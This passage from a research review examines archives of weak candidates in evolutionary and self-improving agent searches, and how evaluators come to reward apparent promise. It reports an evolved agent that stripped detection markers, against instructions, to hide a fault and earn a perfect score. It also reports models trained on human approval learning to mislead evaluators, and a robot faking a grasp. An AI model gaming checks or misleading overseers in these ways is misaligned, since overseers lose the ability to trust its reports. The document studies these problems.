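Somebody also has to decide which differences between behaviours matter, and *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that this makes the whole search depend on the designer's beliefs. Kistemaker and Whiteson measured the effect of this choice in a task where the search had to move a point from one corner of a grid to the opposite corner. Squares that mirrored each other across the line from start to goal were equally likely to lead to the goal, and treating them as equivalent cut the average number of attempts from 63,440 to 27,427. Pairing squares across the other diagonal instead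 left just as many distinct behaviours, but it treated the start as equivalent to the goal, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that two candidates should count as the same when their descendants have similar chances of success. Those chances are close to what "promise" means, and they say nobody can calculate them for a realistic problem. They think choosing a good measure of difference may be as hard as solving the problem itself.

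The best reply is that novelty search requires less knowledge than a reward for progress does. The designer has to know which features matter, but not which values of them are good. Even rough knowledge can be enough. When Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into 16 squares and ignored differences within each one, novelty search needed about three times as many attempts but still solved it. However, a robot's final position is an unusually obvious feature to choose, and nobody has an equally obvious way to measure how different two failed proofs are. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) still uses deceptive mazes as a representative test.

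In Picbreeder, people made the decision based on what they found interesting. Earle and colleagues replaced the people with AI models that interpret images and text. The human collection remained more varied by most of their measures, partly because the models kept breeding from the same few images. Giving the models up to 1,000 different personalities increased the variety, but it also filled 10 to 20 percent of the collection with noisy patterns. Recent language-model systems that maintain archives also require judgements about which candidates are worth keeping.

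### Looking back from a success

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, also by Lehman and Stanley, supports the case against objectives with examples of great discoveries made without a single fixed goal, in natural evolution, technology, mathematics and art. But people choose such examples because they succeeded. Tracing the skull's ancestry leads to a doughnut that turned out to be important, but never to the doughnuts that led nowhere. To find out whether odd-looking images are promising, an overseer would have to trace the descendants of all 9,758 images that Picbreeder users published with recorded ancestry, not just the ancestry of a few.

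Lenski and colleagues found that beneficial mutations were common in the ancestry they traced, but this didn't surprise them because they were looking at the eventual winners.

Woolley and Stanley respond to the objection that Picbreeder found its skull only once by pointing to everything else it found. They think a search should get credit for regularly producing interesting things, even if it never produces the same one twice. That standard is reasonable for a website where any good picture will do, but much less useful to an overseer who needs a solution to one particular problem. The maze and EQU experiments are better evidence for such an overseer, because the researchers set the goal beforehand and counted the runs that failed.

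## Is it better to keep a weak candidate than to reward it?

In Lenski and colleagues' experiment, a damaged program led to EQU only because the right mutation occurred before selection removed the program. A search can rely less on such luck by keeping an archive of earlier candidates that it can return to, so the overseer doesn't have to reward a weak candidate to give it another chance.

### The price of a wrong guess

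Suppose an overseer thinks a failed program is promising, but it is a dead end. If it is the only attempt in its group to earn partial credit, standard GRPO reinforces it as strongly as a success. If the developers notice the mistake a week later, they can restore an earlier copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but they lose everything else the model learned that week.

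Now suppose the overseer stores the program in an archive of 20 candidates, and the search starts from each equally often. About 50 of the next 1,000 attempts start from this dead end and fail. If the overseer then deletes the program, no more attempts are wasted on it.

Underrating a promising program also does less harm in an archive than in training. If an overseer gives the program no credit while other attempts in its group earn some, training makes the model less likely to produce it. In an archive, the program still has some chance of being selected for as long as it stays there.

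Storing a weak candidate can do harm if the model reads it before writing the next one, since the model may copy its faults. Hübotter and colleagues got better results from repeated prompting when they left the failed programs out of the prompt. Once an archive of limited size is full, storing a weak candidate also means dropping another one.

When a guess that a weak program is promising turns out to be right, keeping the program also achieves less than rewarding it, because storing a program doesn't improve the model. An overseer who wants a better model can store the weak program now and reward the model only if a program developed from it succeeds.

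### The best of each kind

An archive that keeps only the highest scorers may soon fill with versions of the same idea. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe MAP-Elites, an algorithm that prevents this by making each candidate compete only with similar ones.

The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features that define the kinds. In a search for fast robots, the features might be height and weight. The algorithm divides the range of each feature into intervals, which gives a grid of cells, and fills some of the cells with random designs. It then repeats these steps:

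1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of the design in it.
2. Measure the copy's speed, height and weight to find the cell it belongs in.
3. Store the copy if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot, which the copy then replaces. Otherwise, discard the copy.

Suppose the fastest short, light robot so far moves at 10 kilometres per hour and the fastest tall, heavy one at 2. The algorithm discards a new short, light robot that moves at 9 but keeps a new tall, heavy one that moves at 3. Speed also has no effect on which stored robot becomes the next parent. If 100 cells are occupied, the slowest and fastest robots in the archive each have a 1 percent chance.

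Keeping a weak candidate can help because a changed copy of it may belong in a different cell. A small change to a slow, tall robot might produce a slightly shorter one that is faster than any robot of that height found so far. Mouret and Clune cite a 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did.

Like novelty search, the method relies on someone choosing features that matter. If height has nothing to do with how robots become fast, the archive will keep slow, tall robots for no benefit.

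### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

In these searches, random mutation produces the new candidates. When the candidates are programs, a language model can produce them instead by reading an old program and writing an improved one. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its 2023 system, FunSearch, as the first demonstration that language models used this way can help discover new, provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem. FunSearch evolved single functions of up to 10 or 20 lines. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) explains that FunSearch showed the model a series of programs from worse to better and asked it to continue the trend. A weak program could therefore be useful as the low end of a comparison.

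*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to FunSearch that can evolve whole files of code and needs thousands of samples from a language model, where FunSearch used millions. The system draws a parent program and several others from a database, shows them to the model and asks for specific edits to the parent. An automatic evaluator scores the result, and promising programs go back into the database. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 requires. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75 percent of the time and improved on it about 20 percent of the time.

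Novikov and colleagues describe the selection rule only in outline. It combines ideas from MAP-Elites with "islands", separate populations that can develop different approaches. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the search balances performance against diversity in properties such as a program's length and complexity. The search might therefore keep a mediocre program because it is the best short one.

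To test whether the database mattered, Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same initial program every time. The results were significantly worse on both tasks they tried, matrix multiplication and a problem about packing spheres. This shows that building on earlier programs helps, but the programs that helped could all have been good ones.

In practice, these searches seem to give weak programs few chances. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as modifying "some of the better-performing programs", and in the encryption paper's description, only top-ranked, correct programs return to the database. A program that gives wrong answers is therefore lost, even if its central idea is good. A "weak" candidate here is usually a valid solution that is slower or larger than the best one.

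*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) uses a simplified search modelled on AlphaEvolve. The search keeps the N programs with the highest scores, but it draws parents for new programs only from the top fifth, in proportion to their scores. If it stores ten programs and the best two score 0.9 and 0.6, those two have a 60 and 40 percent chance of being chosen as a parent. The other eight cannot be chosen, so they cannot serve as stepping stones to better programs.

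*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that uses islands, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. It beat the open-source systems OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine with equal budgets.

*AGAR* (2026) points out that such systems are limited because they score a program on its own performance and not on what its successors achieve. In reinforcement learning terms, their discount factor is zero, so they count only immediate reward. *K-Search* (2026), which writes fast code for computer chips, tries to account for later results by having a language model predict where a change will lead. The model revises its predictions by reading results as they come in, without any change to its weights.

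### Agents that rewrite their own code

The best evidence on keeping weak candidates comes from coding agents, programs that let a language model read files, run commands and edit code. Because an agent is made of code, it can try to improve itself. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses test results instead.

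The search started with one simple agent and ran for 80 iterations. In each one, a language model analyzed a parent agent's failures on a benchmark and proposed an improvement, and the parent edited its own code to add it. The resulting child joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, whatever its score. In the run on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software, 51.3 percent of the children met this standard. The underlying language model's weights never changed, so the search stored agents without reinforcing anything.

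To choose parents, the system gives each agent i the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

Here αᵢ is the agent's benchmark score as a fraction, and nᵢ is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor rises with the score, and the second falls as the agent has more children. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The table shows this calculation for an archive of three agents.

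| Agent | Score | Children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 37.5% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 44.7% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 17.8% |

Agent A starts with a weight of 0.5, more than ten times C's. Once A has four children, its weight falls below B's, and even C has a reasonable chance of being chosen. Any agent can be a parent unless it has a perfect score, which leaves it nothing to improve on the benchmark.

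Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with two alternatives. One kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent. The other, called greedy, always modified the best agent so far. They also tested a version that kept the archive but had the original agent write every modification. For each search, the table gives the best agent's score on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

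| Search | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modify the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it also couldn't return to a strong agent after a bad change, so its failure doesn't show that weak agents are useful. The greedy search could return to a strong agent, and that alone added 16.7 points on SWE-bench. The full system gained another 10.3 points by sometimes building on agents other than the best. Some of those were probably nearly as good as the best, so the weak ones probably contributed less than 10.3 points.

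Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the greedy search's 30.0 percent is well below their range. But Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs for the alternatives. They also gave each method the same number of iterations rather than the same budget. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while a run without an archive, or one in which the original agent wrote every change, cost about $10,000. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025), which studied other systems that design agents, found that the performance gains rarely justified the cost.

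The improvements carried over to other settings. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent from that search solved 30.7 percent of the exercises, compared with 14.2 percent for the starting agent. The best agent from the SWE-bench search solved 28.9 percent without being tuned for Polyglot. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same agent solved 59.5 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the starting agent.

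Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded both. Some of the apparent decline may be noise, however, because Zhang and colleagues tested most working agents on no more than 60 tasks. With 60 tasks, the standard error is about 6 points for an agent whose true success rate is 40 percent. An agent can therefore score lower than its parent without being worse, which is another reason not to delete it after one poor result.

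### A perfect score for hiding the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same system to fix a fault in the language model. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. The agents' code marked each real tool call with special text, so the scoring program detected imitated calls by checking for that text in the model's own writing.

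One agent earned the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its ancestry. It had removed the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the scoring program could no longer detect the fault. Another agent reduced the fault somewhat and scored 1.67. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and report that such cheating was more common when the code was visible.

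People could find the cheat by reading the lines the agent had changed, and they could remove that agent without affecting the rest of the archive. If a model had learned the same trick through reinforcement, there would be no such lines to read or delete. But an archive alone doesn't protect against cheating, because a selection rule that favours high scores is likely to choose the cheating agent as a parent, and its children will inherit the trick unless somebody notices.

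### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine gives weak agents a chance to produce descendants but still assumes that a high score is a sign of promise. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be.

They define an agent's promise as the expected performance of the best agent in its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, when the search ends. The search can't know this in advance, so it uses the estimate

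promise of a ≈ tests passed by a's clade / tests taken by a's clade

Suppose agents A and B have each taken 20 tests and have two children that have also taken 20 each.

| | Own tests passed | First child | Second child | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| Agent B | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 33 of 60 (55%) |

A's own score is 60 percent and B's is 40 percent. But A's children score lower than A, while B's children score higher than B, so B has the higher estimate.

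The search uses Thompson sampling because a few lucky tests could mislead it if it always chose the agent with the highest estimate. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred close to the success rate of the agent's clade, then picks the agent with the highest number. The more tests a clade has taken, the narrower its distribution. In a choice between only A and B, the search would pick B about 86 percent of the time at the start. The distributions also narrow as the budget runs out, so with half of it left and the same results, B's chance would be about 94 percent.

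The system uses the same kind of sampling to decide which agent to test next, but with each agent's own record. Good agents therefore get tested more and count for more in their clade's average, which moves the estimate closer to the performance of the clade's best members. The system also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. It adds a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, so there would be about 55 agents after 800 tests.

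This estimate resembles step scores based on counting successful continuations. Generating those continuations takes extra computation, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine learns from descendants it was creating anyway. But a new agent has no descendants, so at first the search has only the agent's own score. Measuring promise this way still requires the overseer to commit resources to some candidates before knowing whether they are worth developing.

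Wang and colleagues used the finished searches to compare how well their clade estimate and an agent's own score each predicted the score of the agent's best descendant. The agent's own score guides both the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, a system that always modifies the best agent so far. To keep the comparison fair, they calculated the clade estimate without the agent's own tests or the branch containing its best descendant. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none. The weighted figures give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

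| Search and measure | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin, own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley, clade estimate | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The clade estimate did better in every column, although its lead in the unweighted SWE-bench figures is small. Each row comes from a different search with different agents, so part of the gap may reflect the searches rather than the measures. The correlations may also be too high, because each measure helped determine which agents had children in its search. An agent with more descendants is more likely to have a high-scoring one, so a measure can partly cause the success it predicts. Even with that advantage, an agent's own score was only a weak to moderate guide to its descendants' success.

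Wang and colleagues then compared the best agents that the three searches had found after at most 800 tests. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent solved 40 percent, SICA's best agent 50.0, Darwin's 53.3 and Huxley's 56.7. On Polyglot, the starting agent solved 20.3 percent, SICA's best agent 25.4, Darwin's 27.1 and Huxley's 30.5. Huxley's lead over Darwin on SWE-bench is only two tasks, too small to prove much. Huxley also used much less computing time than Darwin, with 517 processor-hours compared with 1,231 on SWE-bench and 347 compared with 2,385 on Polyglot. Part of that saving came from testing one task at a time and running many operations in parallel, not from the clade estimate.

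A longer search with 8,000 tests raised an agent's score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, its score rose from 34.8 to 40.1 percent, slightly above the 39.6 percent scored by a leading human-designed agent with the same language model.

They also prove that an overseer who knew the true promise of each clade could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that finding proofs uses no resources and that every modification uses the same amount. A Gödel machine keeps either the parent or the child at each step, so everything it can reach later belongs to the clade of the one it keeps. The promise of that clade is therefore exactly the value of keeping that agent. The theorem doesn't cover the estimate of a clade's promise,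 which averages over past tests instead of predicting the best future agent.

An agent can earn a high score in a search without being better than the agent the search started from. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) tested 16 winning agents from different evolutionary searches over eight complete passes of two benchmarks. Eight were more reliable than their starting agents and could solve a wider range of tasks, but three were worse in both respects. The rest had mixed results or improved only in reliability.

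### Searches that also train the model

Most of these searches change only programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine also keeps its selection rule fixed, though *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a later system, Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure it uses to make changes. *AGAR* borrows methods from reinforcement learning to choose parents and assign credit to parts of a program, but it doesn't train the language model. Such systems can only store weak candidates.

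Other researchers combine an archive with training. Novikov and colleagues mention a method by Surina and colleagues that keeps fine-tuning the language model with reinforcement learning as the search proceeds. Novikov's team thinks the method needs more investigation before anyone can judge its benefits at AlphaEvolve's scale.

*PACEvolve++* (2026) uses two models. An "advisor" proposes ideas, judges how new they are and selects which changes to try, and a stronger model writes the code. Only the advisor is trained. Early in the search, it learns from how its proposals compare with others in the same group. This is meant to teach it which kinds of change are promising without making it settle on a few high scorers too soon.

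The paper doesn't state outright whether this reinforces weak candidates, but comparing proposals within a group can easily have that effect. Suppose the archive's best program scores 0.8 and four new proposals lead to programs that score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. Their average is 0.35, so under a rule like GRPO's, the last proposal has an advantage of +0.25 even though its program scores below the archive's best. Training would make the advisor more likely to suggest similar changes. It would not directly teach the other model to write the weak program's code, so faults in it would do less lasting harm than under ordinary partial credit. But the advisor could still learn to repeat a mistaken idea about which direction to explore.

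None of these studies directly compared storing a weak candidate with rewarding the same candidate. The case for storing it is therefore indirect. It relies on the argument that storing a bad candidate by mistake does less harm than rewarding one, and on the Darwin Gödel Machine's better results than the greedy search.

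## How do evaluators come to reward the mere appearance of promise?

An overseer can often check whether an attempt has succeeded. A program passes its tests or it doesn't, and software such as Lean can verify every line of a formal proof. Even proofs in ordinary language usually get a clear verdict. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of proofs written by language models, human judges marked each proof right or wrong and flagged fewer than 3 percent as uncertain. (They could also decline to grade a proof that they found too convoluted, so the share of hard cases was probably somewhat higher.)

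Promise is a forecast about later attempts, so the overseer has to rely on signs that usually accompany it, such as a clear plan or a list of completed steps. A policy can produce these signs without getting any closer to a solution.

Mistaken forecasts are also hard to expose. One failed test proves that a program is wrong, but an overseer who sees twenty later attempts fail can't easily tell whether the program was a dead end or the attempts were unlucky. Even if a failed program gives each later attempt a 5 percent chance of success, all twenty will fail about 36 percent of the time.

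### Eighteen out of 116

On hard problems, few failures are likely to be promising, so even a good judge will give most of its rewards to the wrong ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 failed attempts are promising. A judge, either a person or a model, accepts 90 percent of those 20 and wrongly accepts 10 percent of the other 980. It rewards 18 promising attempts and 98 unpromising ones, so only about 16 percent of the attempts it rewards are promising.

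This judge is still much better than chance, since only about 2 percent of failures picked at random would be promising. For at least half of the failures it rewards to be promising, though, it could accept at most 18 of the 980 hopeless ones, an error rate of about 1.8 percent.

The harm from mistakenly accepting the 98 attempts depends on what those attempts have in common. If they are all wrong in different ways, their effects on the policy may partly cancel out, while the 18 promising attempts reinforce whatever method they share. If the judge accepted the 98 because they all end with a confident summary, training will make confident summaries more common.

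Training against the judge then lowers the share of rewarded failures that are promising. The judge already accepts nearly all the promising attempts, so the policy can get more of them accepted only by getting better at the problem. To get more hopeless attempts accepted, it only has to learn which features the judge rewards and add them to everything it writes. If training simply made every accepted attempt more frequent, both kinds would increase in proportion and the share wouldn't change. The table shows what happens if the number of promising attempts stays at 20 and the judge still accepts 18 of them.

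| Hopeless attempts accepted | Failures rewarded | Share that are promising |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 116 | 16% |
| 30% | 312 | 6% |
| 50% | 508 | 4% |
| 90% | 900 | 2% |

In the last row, the judge accepts both kinds equally often, so its approval carries no information. (The share can also fall for a good reason, if promising attempts turn into successes and are no longer failures.)

Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. When the judge can only accept or reject, this happens once every attempt in the group looks promising. The policy has more to gain from a judge that gives marks out of seven, because an attempt that already looks good can still score higher by looking better.

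### A hand in front of the ball

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simple case with human evaluators. The project trained simulated robots on a reward function fitted to people's choices between pairs of short video clips. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

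*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes such mistakes mathematically. An attempt has certain features, each present to some degree. The evaluator's feedback is the sum, over all features, of how much they value the feature times how much of it they *believe* is present. Suppose the only feature is a firm grip, which the evaluator values at 1. In one clip, the fingers touch the ball but it slips, and the evaluator correctly puts the grip at 0.3. In another, the hand is only in front of the ball, so the true grip is 0, but the evaluator believes it is 0.9. The fake attempt therefore scores three times as high as the real one, even though the evaluator values the right feature.

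OpenAI fixed the problem by adding lines to the scene that helped people judge depth. This worked because the evaluators had been missing something that could be shown to them. Lang and Forré point out that an evaluator may see an entire attempt and still be unable to judge it, for example when deciding whether a mathematical proof is correct. It is even harder to judge whether an unfinished proof could lead to a complete one, because that depends on steps that haven't been written.

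The same OpenAI project provides some of the best evidence that people can recognise real progress. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The robot began with random movements, so the evaluator must at first have been choosing whichever of two failures was more like a backflip. The result looked more elegant than the one from a reward function that the researchers had spent two hours writing. Human feedback also worked better than the normal reward in some other tasks, which OpenAI attributes to people shaping the reward better than its designer had.

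A backflip is easy to judge because anyone can see how far a body has turned. OpenAI acknowledges that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

### What the overseer can't see

Christiano explained in 2016 why even a very intelligent overseer might still be fooled. Suppose the overseer knows more than the system about what makes an output good. Then the system's best guess about the overseer's score is also its best guess about the output's true quality, so trying to score well is the same as trying to do well.

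Even an overseer who is smarter than the system may not meet this condition. The system has access to the computation that produced its output, which can reveal things about the output that the overseer has no way of knowing.

Christiano gives the example of asking a system to draw a picture when originality matters a great deal. The system copies an existing picture and changes a few details. It needs to look at only one picture to do this, but the overseer would have to compare the result with every existing picture to be sure that it is original.

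Showing the overseer how the system made the picture would help, and this is easy if there is a record of which painting the system looked at. It is much harder if the system memorised the painting during training, because the copy then comes from its weights. Developers could also train the system to explain its work, but a truthful explanation sometimes lowers the score. Christiano hoped that tricks of this kind would work only on an overseer who doesn't know how the system arrived at its output.

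Failed attempts leave even more room for such tricks. Suppose an unfinished proof ends by stating that the remaining case is routine. The policy may have written this after failing several times to prove that case, or without trying it. The claim takes one line to write, but checking it could take the overseer hours. A judge would count the missing case as an error in a supposedly complete proof, but expects gaps in an unfinished one, so the claim looks like a fair account of what remains.

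### Learning to convince people

The best-known experiment on this danger tested finished answers, which should be easier to judge than promise. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether ordinary training on human approval makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually through a reward model.)

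In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it separately with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two easiest tests. This imitated human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

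People then judged the model's outputs on 250 questions per task. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests. They weren't told whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Mistaken judgements, before and after |
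|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. After training, the question-answering model still invented evidence for wrong answers, but the evidence was more relevant and its arguments were more consistent. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas before training they had typically failed the first one.

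In one example, the trained model and the earlier model both wrote incorrect programs. The trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the benchmark's own tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3 percent, but the evaluators' tests revealed errors only in the earlier model's program. An overseer who gave partial credit based on the evaluators' evidence would have rewarded the program that met less of the requirement.

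The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain these results. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

Later work by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on these figures. They examined the code and found that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument but not the passage, so they could not determine which answer was right. The policy received a shortened passage that, in about 86 to 88 percent of cases, lacked the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward model, the policy chose the same answer letter about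 98 percent of the time.

They then repeated this version of the experiment with a newer Llama model, full passages for both the policy and the reward model, and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, instead of falling as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer declined.

The criticism also has limits. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three training set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They looked more briefly at the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut off and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since human evaluators also work with limited information, but their paper doesn't mention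 this.

We therefore can't tell from the numbers in the table how often normal RLHF has this effect. But the faulty version of the experiment is a fairly good model of an overseer who judges promise. Its reward model couldn't see the passage with the facts needed to tell which answer was right, so it could only reward persuasive arguments. When the passage was restored, correct answers became the easier way to earn reward. No such passage exists for an overseer judging a failed attempt at an unsolved problem.

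Chandna and colleagues accept that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. It also cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs. If this bias also affects partial credit, an overseer who favours one approach to a problem will tend to overrate failed attempts that use it.

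### Marks for unfinished proofs

Language models can also act as judges. Mathematical proofs are a good test of these judges, because experts can grade the same proofs with partial credit and researchers can compare the two sets of marks.

In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote proofs for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight people with doctoral training and seven language models scored the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass. Four of the seven language models clearly scored too high. Their average scores exceeded the experts' by up to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick.

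Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2 percent of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7 percent. Even if the model passed every proof that the experts passed, it must also have passed at least 22.5 of the 32.3 percent that they rejected, which is at least about 70 percent of the rejected proofs. The judge in the base-rate example accepted only 10 percent of hopeless attempts, and most of the failures it rewarded were still hopeless.

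Evaluators seem to overrate weak proofs the most. *RefGrader* (2025) gave language models a competition problem and an attempted proof, and told them to find every error before giving a mark out of 7. When a model mismarked a proof that deserved 3 or less, its mark was usually a few points too high. The models tended to give credit for incomplete outlines.

An outline takes little effort to write and can look promising, since it can name the right theorem and divide the problem into sensible parts without proving anything. Writing style also matters. Gonzalez and colleagues cite earlier studies in which automatic judges relied heavily on style and favoured text that sounded authoritative. In their own work, they found that models such as Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes rewarded persuasive language without sound logic behind it.

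*RefGrader* also identifies a difficulty that would remain if judges ignored style completely. To give fair credit for an unfinished approach, a judge has to know whether it can work. A judge that can't complete the proof that way can't settle this by solving the problem with another method. Judges might therefore be least reliable on unfamiliar approaches, which are the ones an overseer would most like to know about when the usual methods have failed.

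Generosity does little harm in GRPO if it is uniform. When a judge gives every attempt two extra marks, the group's average also rises by two and the advantages stay the same. Uneven generosity is worse because it can hide real differences in quality. Suppose an empty outline deserves 0 and a half-finished proof deserves 3, but the judge gives them 3 and 4. The gap shrinks from three marks to one, so an ordinary grading error can reverse the order. A generous judge also brings failed attempts closer to complete proofs, because complete proofs can't score above 7.

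### Judges with a marking scheme

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) found in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* that automatic judges can do much better with the right information. Five experts with experience in top mathematics competitions marked 435 proofs, written by three models, on a scale from 0 to 7. Six language models then marked the same proofs with different kinds of help. The table shows how far each judge's marks were above or below the experts' on average.

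| Judge | No help | Known solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Every model marked too generously when it had neither a known solution nor a marking scheme. Giving the models a known solution reduced this bias somewhat, and giving them a marking scheme reduced it much more. With both, all six models were more generous than with the scheme alone, and only o3's average marks moved closer to the experts'.

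A marking scheme lists what earns marks and what doesn't. One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad is to prove that certain polynomials have a root that isn't a real number. The scheme gives 1 mark for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 more for a counting argument that finds two related polynomials with a zero coefficient in the same position. The last two steps, which turn this into a contradiction, earn 2 marks each. An attempt that stops after the counting argument can get at most 3 marks. Just stating theorems or working through particular examples earns 0, however well written the attempt is.

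For training with GRPO, the order of the marks matters more than their average. With no help, DeepSeek-R1's marks had a rank correlation of 0.10 with the experts'. Ignoring ties, it ordered about 55 percent of pairs of proofs as the experts did, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. The marking scheme raised the correlation to 0.45, or about 73 percent of pairs. The best judge without help, o3, already ordered about 72 percent of pairs as the experts did. Adding both the scheme and the known solution raised this only to 75 percent, and o3 improved mostly by giving lower marks on average.

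Ma and colleagues built their best grader by giving a strong model the marking scheme and the known solution and combining several of its marks for each proof. On average, its marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 points. They then used it to choose the best of 16 proofs for each problem. The experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for their own choices and 2.48 for those of a judge that only decided between right and wrong. A judge that can rank flawed proofs has an advantage when most of the attempts are flawed.

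Some of this agreement arises because the experts had the same marking schemes as the grader. A judge that follows the scheme will tend to agree with them, including about what to undervalue, although Ma and colleagues did tell the experts to give credit for valid alternative methods. The marks also measure how much of a proof an attempt contains, not whether it would help a policy finish the proof. The grader only chose among completed attempts and wasn't used to train a policy, so the study can't show whether it would remain accurate if a policy were trained to maximize its scores.

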